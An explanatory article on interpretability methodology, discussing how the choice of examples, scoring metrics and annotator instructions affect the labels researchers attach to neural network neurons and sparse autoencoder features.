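# How annotation practice shapes conclusions about what neural network features mean

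## What is a feature label, and how is one made?

A feature label is a word, phrase or sentence that describes what one small part of a neural network responds to. "Arabic script", "dog faces" and "TV shows" are examples. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, attach thousands of these labels to network parts. They use the labels to compare methods, describe how a network is organised, and explain why a model gave a particular answer. People write some labels, and language models write others, many of which people rate or check.

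### Neurons, features and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the layer before it. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a toy example with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active (1) on the dogs and the cat and inactive (0) on the rest, so its activations are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the right label is "pets". The six pictures form the probing dataset, the collection of inputs that researchers run through a network to find out what its parts respond to. Real probing datasets can contain millions of words or images, too many for anyone to review for each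 neuron, so annotators usually see only the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the neuron responds most strongly. Here those would be the dogs and the cat, which also fit the label "animal". An annotator who never sees the bear, the monkey or the flamingo can't rule that label out.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. One suspected cause is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept represented by its own weighted combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the network's internal activity. In the broad sense, a feature is any neuron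 or direction that researchers treat as one unit and give a meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity **x** as a sum of a few active features out of a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(**x**) is that feature's activation, and **b** is a constant. The SAE is trained to reproduce **x** accurately while using few features at once. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely produced a dictionary of 4,096 features.

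One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. "Arabic script" is therefore an excellent label for the strong activations but doubtful for the weakest. A program could compute these shares because Arabic letters have their own range of character codes. Most concepts can't be identified by character codes. A person or a model has to read the text to judge whether it fits a feature about fantasy games, another example from the same paper.

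### From activations to a published claim

One example shows how researchers get from activations to a conclusion. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a language model with 16 layers and 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each. They drew ten neurons at random from every layer, 160 in total, including neuron 1935 in layer 16.

The researchers first chose their inputs, using the model's training text, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split it into sentences and recorded the neuron's activation on every prefix of each sentence. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". The choice of text determines which features activate at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through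 a model with a large SAE, and 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never activated.

The next step was to choose examples. Geva and colleagues kept the 25 sentence openings with the highest activation. Bricken and colleagues later rejected this practice for their own human ratings, reasoning that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning at high activations and several at lower ones. They divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them.

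The annotators were graduate students in language processing. The researchers instructed them to find patterns that recur in at least three of the 25 openings, describe each pattern in words, and classify it as "shallow" (such as a recurring phrase) or "semantic" (such as a recurring topic). The openings for neuron 1935 included "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's". The student wrote "TV shows" and chose "semantic". At this step the researchers decided who would annotate, how much repetition counts as a pattern, and which categories annotators could choose.

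Only one student looked at each neuron, so the study did not measure whether a second reader would have agreed. Other projects collect several labels per unit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILANNOTATIONS, a vision dataset with three labels per unit.

The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so a one-phrase label will often leave something out. To turn the labels into a result, Geva and colleagues set aside their wording and counted how many sentence openings in each layer fell under a shallow pattern, a semantic one, both or neither. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. They concluded that lower layers capture surface patterns and upper layers capture meaning. The label "TV shows" was part of the evidence for this conclusion, and came from a set of ten neurons that represented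 the 4,096 in their layer.

### Four kinds of human data

The students' work was a description of features. People supply at least three other kinds of data, and each answers a different question.

Concept marks are the most indirect. People mark where concepts such as "wheel" or "red" occur in a set of inputs, with no feature in view, and a program later compares the marks with a feature's activations. A common score is intersection over union, which is the number of places where the concept is present and the feature is active, divided by the number of places where at least one of these is true. For the "pets" neuron, "pet" scores 1, "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.5. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used existing human marks on images in a similar way to compare SAEs of different sizes, so nobody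 had to annotate the features themselves. Marks can show whether a feature's activity coincides with a concept only if somebody thought to mark that concept.

A label can also be a description that someone writes after looking at examples that activate the feature. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), an early study of vision networks, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme on one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To guard against careless work, the form included three decoy images that workers had to reject before they could submit it. The resulting label is one person's account of what the examples shown have in common, in words that the researchers did not have to foresee.

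In an interpretability rating, the annotator judges how clear a feature's pattern is, on a numerical scale or by sorting features into classes, without recording what the pattern is. This is useful for comparing large groups of features. But two people can both give a feature 80 out of 100 with different patterns in mind, and their matching scores will look like agreement.

In a check of fit, the annotator receives a finished label, or a set of examples that stands in for one, and decides whether it matches a given input. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used this kind of check on texts that a language model wrote to match a feature's known examples. Some of these texts failed to activate the feature, either because the texts were poor or because the feature missed cases it should have caught. Annotators compared 102 texts with the features' examples without knowing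 the source of each text. The set included real activating texts, texts written for unrelated features, and the texts that had failed. Annotators judged the failed texts nearly as relevant as the real ones, so the failures were mainly due to the features missing cases. The test covered only features whose labels already had high automated scores, and the result may not hold for less clear features. A check of fit also doesn't show whether some other label would fit better.

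### What published claims take from this data

Researchers often claim that one method yields more interpretable features than another. Bricken and colleagues claimed that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons, based partly on ratings by one of the researchers, who did not know which items were features and which were neurons. He scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it, while the median interval of an SAE feature scored 12. The researchers loosely considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Crowd workers also rated SAE features higher in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), giving randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6.

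*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design and reached a different result. One author, again without knowing where each feature came from, sorted 200 features from a larger model into "superficial", "conceptual" and "uninterpretable". Of the 50 SAE features, 15 were interpretable, compared with 14 of the 50 plain neurons. The study differed from Bricken's in its model, its examples (only the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly), its form of answer (three categories instead of a scored rubric) and its judge. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Samples of 50 are also too small to detect a moderate difference. Whether SAE features are more interpretable than neurons therefore remains an open question, partly because the annotation procedures differed.

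The claim that later layers hold more meaning has broader support from several kinds of data, including the descriptions that Geva and colleagues collected and concept matches in vision networks. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that units in a scene-classifying network matched 51 object classes in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan an image for local patterns) and 28 two layers earlier. Matches to object parts peaked in that earlier layer. These counts depend on which objects and parts were on the list. In a test that needs no annotator, Geva and colleagues deleted the last token from the top examples of 1,600 neurons and found that this changed activations less in the upper layers. This is good evidence that upper neurons depend less on the exact final word, but it does not establish that they depend on topics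 instead, and the label "semantic" came from the students.

A third sort of claim concerns a single mechanism, for example that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose between "is" and "are". Marks and colleagues tested such claims by intervention. They gave the model "The teacher", replaced one feature's activation with its value on "The teachers", and estimated how far the model's preference moved from "is" towards "are". A large shift is causal evidence that the feature affects the choice of verb. It does not show that the feature represents plural nouns in general rather than, say, groups of people. That part of the claim comes from the label, which a person wrote after looking at what activates the feature and what it promotes.

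The work of labelling also limited what Marks and colleagues could claim. In their case study of verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like …"), they set a strict cutoff to keep the number of parts to annotate manageable. The 86 parts that remained together accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

### Why human labels still matter

Language models now write most feature labels. Paulo and colleagues showed a model 40 activating examples per feature and put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. No team of people could label features at that scale. In newer systems, such as the one described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), AI agents propose competing labels and test them on new prompts. People still do some of the most detailed work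 by hand. Researchers spent about a day on each small circuit they interpreted for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

Models also score the labels, usually by trying to predict from a label where its feature will be active, but these scores have weaknesses too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices changed scores more than the design of the SAE did. For one popular score on a small model, the draw of examples alone explained 59% of the variance, and the SAE design explained less than 7%. Ye and colleagues found that the neurons of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, averaged 0.68 on an automated score, compared with 0.78 for the SAE features of the trained network.

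An automated score therefore needs an outside standard, and researchers generally use the judgments of a small group of people. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, justifies its model judge by comparing it with three annotators on 30 features. The judge's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the machine-written interpretations of 40 features, and the automated score agreed with their verdicts of plausible or implausible on more than 92% of them.

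## How does the choice of examples shown to annotators affect the label?

Annotators who see only top-activating inputs can't rule out a label that is too broad, as the "pets" example showed, because they can check only whether those inputs fit the label. Even so, Oikarinen and colleagues say that rating a label against these inputs is perhaps the most common way to evaluate it.

### Recall, precision and correlation

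Suppose a neuron is active only on pictures of dogs. The probing dataset has 1,000 images, of which 50 show dogs and 150 show other animals. The ten top-activating images all show dogs, so an annotator will find that the labels "dog" and "animal" both fit all ten.

The difference appears only over the whole dataset. A label works as a prediction that the feature will be active on every input that fits the label and inactive on the rest. Two fractions show how good the prediction is:

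recall = (inputs that activate the feature and fit the label) ÷ (inputs that activate the feature)

precision = (inputs that activate the feature and fit the label) ÷ (inputs that fit the label)

For "dog", precision and recall are both 50/50, or 1. For "animal", recall is still 50/50, but precision is 50/200, or 0.25, because the neuron doesn't activate on three quarters of the animals. A broad enough label always has high recall. For example, "depictions" fits every picture, so it has perfect recall for any neuron in a vision network.

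Recall and precision treat a feature as either on or off. Correlation also takes account of how strong each activation is:

ρ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here n is the number of inputs, aᵢ is the feature's activation on input i, and cᵢ is 1 if the label fits that input and 0 if it doesn't. The μ and σ terms are the averages and standard deviations of the a and c values. The correlation is 1 when the activation rises and falls exactly with the label, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

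Now suppose a different neuron is active on all 200 animals, but most strongly on dogs. Its top ten images could be the same ten dogs. "Animal" is the right label for this neuron, and "dog" covers only a quarter of the images that activate it. The table gives the scores for both neurons, counting each activation as either on or off.

| Neuron | Label | Fit on top ten | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
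|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on dogs only | "dog" | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active on dogs only | "animal" | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Active on all animals | "dog" | 10 of 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Active on all animals | "animal" | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four labels score perfectly on the top ten images, although two of them are wrong. Scores on these images measure recall only if "active" means "among the ten strongest activations". Recall over all activations can be much lower, as it is for "dog" in the third row.

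The label "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and a label is too narrow if it names only one of the meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

### Which scores detect a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label, most of them from earlier studies. They started with a concept that matched a neuron well, then changed the record of which inputs contained it. In the missing labels test, they unmarked a random half of the inputs recorded as containing the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they marked random additional inputs until the number of marked inputs had doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound scoring method should give a lower score after either change.

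They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests. Recall fell for 99% of the real neurons when marks were missing, but for none of them when there were extra marks, because extra marks can't reduce the number of active inputs that fit the label. Precision almost always fell when there were extra marks, but it fell for only 46% of neurons when marks were missing.

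Five scores passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, a relative of correlation that does not subtract the averages
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- intersection over union
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall at different activation cutoffs

Passing is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a test on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron represents one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, and recall reached 0.67.

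Mixing top-activating inputs with random ones, a popular compromise, did not solve the problem. Correlation failed the extra labels test when the researchers calculated it from 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones, because most concepts are rare. If a label fits one image in 1,000, a random draw of 25 will contain no such image about 97.5% of the time, and the sample then cannot show that the label is too broad. In the simulations, every score except recall could detect an over-broad label when the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are usually active on far fewer.

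### Two crowd studies with different rankings

Two studies of labels for vision networks suggest that the choice of examples can change which labelling method appears best. Both studies evaluate CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect chooses a label from a long list of words using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Describe-and-Dissect composes its own labels, using one model to caption the images that most activate a neuron and a language model to summarise what the captions have in common. It then generates new images for each candidate label and chooses a label based mainly on how strongly these images activate the neuron.

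Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, introduced Describe-and-Dissect, a method for labeling neurons, and tested it with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the main test, three workers evaluated each of 800 neurons from four layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Each worker saw a neuron's ten top-activating images and four labels from competing methods. They rated how accurately each label described most of the images, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then chose the best label. Describe-and-Dissect's labels averaged 4.15 and were chosen as best 51% of the time, compared with 3.67 and 23% for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. Results were similar on a smaller network, ResNet-18.

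*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, covered the whole activation range. It compared five methods for labelling neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Workers saw one label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that fitted the label. The researchers then estimated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations.

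The probing dataset had 50,000 images, too many to show workers for every label, so the study used 180 per label. It favoured the images that matter most for the correlation, mainly those that activate the neuron strongly and also fit the label according to the SigLIP model. It then corrected for the uneven selection, so an image with ten times the normal chance of selection counted a tenth as much. The final score therefore estimates the correlation over all 50,000 images, although workers saw a small, deliberately skewed sample.

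| Study | Network and measure | Describe-and-Dissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50, average rating on top ten images | 4.15 | 3.67 |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50, share of choices as best label | 51% | 23% |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | ResNet-50, correlation over all images | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | Vision transformer, correlation over all images | 0.069 | 0.093 |

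On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead and the two methods tied, while on the vision transformer CLIP-Dissect moved ahead. The reversal is less certain than the tie, because the gap of 0.025 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, if the two averages are treated as independent, and could easily be chance. Two other results also favor CLIP-Dissect. Combining the workers' answers with SigLIP's predictions widened the gap to 0.157 against 0.090, though this partly reflects the model's predictions rather than human judgment. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used half as many images per label and found 0.123 against 0.067 from human answers alone.

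The change in ranking may not be due to the examples alone, because the two studies also differed in other ways. The later one replaced the language model inside Describe-and-Dissect, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the smaller Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers argue that this did not make the results worse, because an older Llama model had already matched or beaten GPT-3.5 at the task. The earlier study averaged over four layers of ResNet-50, and the later one used only the last of them. The workers met the same entry requirements, but they were presumably different people, and they had a different task. Nobody has yet given the same labels to the same workers with both sets of examples, which would isolate the effect of the examples.

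A test without annotators supports the later ranking. For each class in three image collections, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activation separated that class from the others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Neurons picked using CLIP-Dissect's labels scored higher in all three collections. The scores were 0.763 and 0.697 in one collection, while the smallest gap was 0.727 to 0.723. CLIP-Dissect's labels were therefore at least as useful for finding a neuron that detects a given thing.

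The two crowd results can both be right, because Describe-and-Dissect may be better at describing a neuron's strongest activations without being better at describing its overall behaviour. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the poor results of methods based on language models partly to uneven quality and partly to their focus on top-activating images, which leads to overly specific labels. Such a label can fit ten images very well and miss most of the weaker activations.

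Linear Explanations performed best in the later study, and the researchers describe it as the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole activation range. The result fits their account, but the evidence is limited. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network when only human answers were counted. The lead became significant only when SigLIP's guesses were included, and the winning version of Linear Explanations had used SigLIP to find its labels. The same research group also developed three of the five methods, including Linear Explanations, although the study overturned the group's earlier result for Describe-and-Dissect.

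None of the methods did well in absolute terms. The best average correlation was about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation in activation, although workers' mistakes also lower such figures. Some neurons had much better labels, with correlations above 0.5 for the clearest ones in the vision transformer. One neuron in that network appears to respond only to ibex and mountain goats. A neuron in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single word will describe it well.

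### There is more than one "top ten"

Even researchers who want only the strongest examples have to decide how to rank them, because a vision neuron often has a separate activation for each part of an image. If a neuron responds to a small detail, ranking images by their average activation might give quite different top images from ranking them by their strongest activation. Bai and colleagues used the average, as CLIP-Dissect does. They acknowledge that using the strongest activation would probably have favoured MILAN, one of the competing methods, and that no choice is fair to every method.

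Cropping also affects the label. For one ResNet-50 neuron, close crops around the most active regions suggested "blue", while the uncropped images suggested "aquatic". Bai and colleagues prefer to include both kinds of image because crops alone can produce vague or misleading labels. But if all the blue regions in the sample are water, both labels fit however the images are presented, and deciding between them would take a picture of something blue on dry land.

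Describe-and-Dissect generates new images partly to tell a real response from a coincidence in the dataset. In a comparison on 200 neurons, this step raised the average human rating of the labels from 3.84 to 3.97. Raters judged the labels on each neuron's top-activating images, so their ratings could not measure one of the step's main possible benefits, eliminating labels that are too broad.

### Labels outside their original dataset

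The top-activating examples also depend on the dataset that researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched several text collections for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences for the same neuron shared one clear pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another. Annotators who saw only one collection could agree on a label and still be wrong about the neuron. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and they advised testing any proposed meaning on more than one dataset.

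*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested SAE features of the language model Llama 3.1 on newly written texts. Another model had already labelled the features from text that activated them. One feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed this feature and gave Llama the start of a sentence about a funeral, it wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature therefore influenced the model's choice of words, so its response to "coffin" was more than noise.

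A second feature's label referred to exposure to hazards or influential experiences. The feature responded just as readily to a photographer setting a camera's exposure, so a label about the word "exposure" would have fitted better. Both labels fail on recall, which top examples are supposed to measure. Their recall may have been high on the original text but dropped on text with more coffins or cameras.

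Tests supported other labels. A coffee feature in an earlier layer responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences with increasing relevance to coffee. However, it did not respond to some specialist words, such as "ristretto" and "portafilter". Ronge and colleagues present selected cases to warn against generalising from good examples, so their results don't show how often labels fail.

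Researchers can also generate the new data. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) fed each label to an image generator and scored the label by the probability that a generated picture activated the neuron more than an ordinary photograph did, so 0.5 is chance. For 50 neurons in ResNet-50, labels from CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 on average. Labels from MILAN, a model that learned to write them from people's descriptions of top-activating images, scored 0.44. The gap between the two methods had looked modest, at 3.67 to 3.21, in the ratings that Bai and colleagues collected on top images.

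Part of the new gap may come from the image generator, which handles labels such as "white areas" or "nothing" poorly. The test can also miss labels that are too narrow. Pictures of dogs will activate a neuron that responds to all animals, so "dog" can score very well for that neuron. The two measures in *CoSy* are among those that failed the missing labels test. Generated images therefore tend to hide labels that are too narrow, while top-activating images tend to hide the opposite error, so a label that does well on both has passed a harder test than either one alone.

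### When top examples are enough

The main argument for top examples is that a person can judge ten images on one screen in seconds. Even with careful sampling, *Beyond Top Activations* needed 180 images for each label.

Top examples also show what an input probably contains when the feature responds very strongly. Someone who plans to act only on very strong activations may not need to know more, and for that purpose "Arabic script" is a good label for the feature described earlier. A claim that a feature detects dogs needs more evidence, because it implies that dogs generally activate the feature and that other animals don't.

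Top examples are most promising for labeling features with a single meaning. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on top examples might do better on SAE features than on ordinary neurons, because SAE features are more likely to have one meaning. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Top examples alone also can't show which features have a single meaning, since polysemantic ones can look consistent at high activations. The misses in the sensitivity study described earlier suggest that even a single meaning doesn't guarantee high precision.

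Automated scores for SAE labels often draw on a wider range of text. Most of them test predictions in new contexts, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) explain in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. In one such test, the research group EleutherAI samples activating texts from all deciles of a feature's activation range and adds 20 random texts that don't activate it. Sampling from all deciles exposes labels that fit only the strongest activations. The random texts are less informative because few will come close to fitting a label about something rare.

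Near misses are more useful than random examples for showing that a label is too broad. FALCON, a labelling method for vision networks, looks for images that resemble a neuron's top-activating images but barely activate it. In the dog example, ten random images would include only one or two animals other than dogs. Ten chosen pictures of cats, horses and bears would show that "animal" is too broad, and they would only double the annotator's work. A set chosen this way can rule out a label, but it can't measure precision over the whole dataset unless researchers correct for how they chose the images.

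## How far do written instructions decide what annotators report?

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) asked three annotators to name groups of words that BERT represents in similar ways. The instructions told them to put semantics first and syntax second. The finished set had 152 semantic labels and one syntactic label. This imbalance could reflect BERT itself, the instructions, or both.

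### A rule that puts meaning first

The researchers recorded BERT's internal activity for about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles. In each layer, they grouped the occurrences into 1,000 clusters with similar activity. Annotators had to work out what the occurrences in a cluster had in common. This is much the same job as interpreting a feature, although a cluster isn't a feature in the strict sense because it isn't a neuron or a direction.

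The annotators worked on 279 clusters from the last layer. For each cluster, they saw a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and the sentences the words came from. They decided whether the cluster was meaningful and then named it. They judged 243 of the clusters meaningful. The instructions included a sample cluster of two-digit numbers named "semantic:number".

This produced 174 distinct labels. Of these, 152 were semantic, 11 were lexical (about spelling, such as "hyphenated"), 10 were morphological (about word forms, such as superlative adjectives), and one was syntactic, for words that open a sentence.

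Suppose the words in each of 100 clusters share both a topic and a grammatical role, and an annotator must give each cluster one label. An annotator told to put semantics before grammar would write 100 semantic labels, and reversing that rule would produce 100 grammatical labels for the same model.

The real annotators could record more than one property, and often did. They labelled one cluster, which includes "Clashes", "Cops", "Arguments" and "Counterfeiting", for sentence position, capital letters and political demonstrations. All of these words can open a sentence, but counterfeiting has little to do with demonstrations. A rule to look for a meaning may encourage annotators to settle for a loose one. But they also reported the position, and for a cluster of superlatives ending in "-est", they labelled the ending and the grammatical form. So the rule didn't stop them from reporting grammar,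 although it may have made them less likely to.

The 152 to 1 ratio of semantic to syntactic labels also exaggerates the imbalance. It counts distinct labels rather than clusters, so every new country or sport adds a semantic label, while the one syntactic label is counted once even though it appears on at least ten clusters. The researchers classified parts of speech such as "verb" as morphology, though these could equally count as syntax. They also removed closed-class words (such as "of", "the" and "they") before clustering. These words mostly serve a grammatical function, so some grammatical clusters could not form.

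As a partial check that did not involve the rule, the same paper used a program to compare all 1,000 last-layer clusters with existing categories. The program counted a match when 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Parts of speech matched 297 clusters, and a scheme of semantic tags matched 96. Grammar is much more prominent in these results than in the annotators' labels. But a cluster of German towns will match "proper noun" whatever led BERT to group them, and the semantic scheme had only 73 tags, too few for distinctions as fine as the annotators made. Annotators labeled about 4% of their clusters as sentence position, and the program found that pattern in 3.5%, so the rule does not seem to have kept annotators from reporting it.

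### How to separate the rule from the model

All three annotators worked under the same rule, so the study can't show how much of the result is due to it. A direct test would give the same clusters to two new, randomly assigned groups, one told to put semantics first and the other syntax. A third group with no priority rule would show what annotators do by default.

The new groups should start without the original labels. Dalvi and colleagues gave annotators the labels accepted in earlier rounds to speed up the work, which makes early categories easy to reuse. The comparison should also use the share of clusters with each type of label, not the number of distinct labels. If the shares barely differed between the groups, the clusters themselves would better explain the original result. If the shares reversed, the original counts would be poor evidence about BERT.

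A mixed result seems most likely. Annotators would probably give the "-est" cluster the same grammatical label under either rule, but they might relabel a cluster of German surnames as "proper nouns".

Sometimes there are good reasons to prefer one of two true labels. BERT's activity separated decimal numbers used for percentages from those used for money. "Number" is true of both clusters, but only a label about meaning tells them apart. This difference between the clusters supports giving them semantic labels, independently of the annotation rule.

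### What other wordings invite

Other studies set different tasks. For the vision dataset MILANNOTATIONS, workers had to "summarize everything shown" inside the highlighted regions of 15 images, in one sentence. The instructions added that the regions might show the same thing or several different things. In its main text, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* instead describes the task as finding what is common to the regions. Workers could follow the written instructions by listing what they saw, without looking for the shared property that this description requires.

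The dataset contains both kinds of answer, sometimes for the same unit. One worker described a unit as "whiskers of animals and flowers", another as "items with many thin lines in a row", and a third as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The first label is too narrow if the unit responds to thin lines in general, but it is the best of the three if the unit responds to whiskers and flowers for unrelated reasons. In that case, a request for a common theme would have discouraged the worker from giving the best label.

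Letting annotators write lists also affects how researchers can use the labels later. The same researchers trained a model on these descriptions to label new neurons, then looked for neurons whose labels mention very dissimilar things, such as animals and vehicles, on the theory that these are weak points where a network is easy to fool. If the instructions had demanded a single theme, the model would probably have learned to write fewer such labels.

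In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a narrower task to the three people who checked their model judge. The annotators saw 15 texts with the activating words highlighted and wrote one sentence of at most 30 words on what the "neuron" (here an SAE feature) activates on. The sentence had to cover all the activating words without being too specific or too broad, and annotators had to pay attention to capital letters and punctuation where relevant.

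The instructions supplied four model answers:

- the word "knows" in rhetorical questions
- verbs related to decisions and preferences
- the letters "Ent" at the start of words
- text about government economic policy

This wide range should make people more willing to report spelling or a class of words. But every answer names exactly one pattern, and the request for a short, simple sentence makes it awkward to name two, as in "academic citations, and also Korean text". For a polysemantic feature, an annotator may name only the main pattern or choose a vague phrase that covers everything.

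The language model that wrote the labels in this study received nearly the same instructions as the human annotators, including the same four answer choices. This shared wording may partly explain the close match, described earlier, between people and the model judge.

Geva and colleagues, by contrast, asked for every recurring pattern. The table compares the four tasks, but its last two columns are inferences from the wording of the instructions, not measured effects.

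| Study | Task | Encourages | Discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Name a group of words, semantics before syntax | Topics and kinds of thing | Grammatical labels where a topic is available |
| *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | Summarise everything in the highlighted regions in one sentence | Lists, including lists of unrelated things | The search for an abstract common property |
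| Jin and colleagues | Write one short sentence on what the neuron activates on | A single rule, which may concern spelling or word class | Several unrelated meanings |
| Geva and colleagues | Describe each pattern found in at least three of 25 texts | Several patterns per neuron | Patterns that appear only once or twice |

### Annotators may favour topics without a rule

Marks and colleagues noticed a similar preference for meaning over syntax, although they describe no rule that required it. Their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers from a Slack channel. For each feature or neuron, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose predicted probability changed most with it switched off. They also saw example texts, shaded darker blue where activation was stronger. They wrote a description of each feature or neuron and scored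 its interpretability and "semantic complexity" from 0 to 100.

Besides the randomly chosen units, they rated the units with the largest estimated effects on two tasks: verb agreement across a relative clause and telling professors from nurses by their biographies. The table gives the average interpretability scores.

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
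| Top 30 for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

SAE features scored higher in all three comparisons. But Marks and colleagues noticed that annotators often made the same error in their written descriptions, grouping examples by meaning, as in "text about politics", and ignoring syntactic context, as in "plural nouns". The researchers call this a "design bias" and suggest testing other versions of the instructions, but they don't report how often the error occurred.

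Looking only for topics could also have affected the scores, because it would make grammatical features seem unclear. The form may have contributed to this by asking about "semantic complexity" but not about syntax. Features that matter for verb agreement are the most likely to have a grammatical role, and they scored almost 20 points lower than the biography features. A simpler explanation, however, is that many of the biography features respond to obvious words such as "nurse" or "she". The ratings can't separate these explanations, because nobody rated the same features on a form that asked about grammar.

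Overlooking grammar is a particular problem for claims about mechanisms, such as the earlier verb agreement example, which depends on the label "plural nouns".

### Patterns copied from sample answers

More direct evidence that instructions shape answers comes from language datasets, not from features. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of them collections of questions. Crowd workers wrote the items after reading instructions that included a few example items. For each benchmark, the researchers identified by hand the most common word pattern in the examples, then searched the collected items for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the collected items.

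In one part of MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three sample questions in the instructions asked "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the final test set. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can track who or what a text refers to, variations on "What is the name" made up 36% of the sample questions in the instructions and almost 60% of the questions workers wrote.

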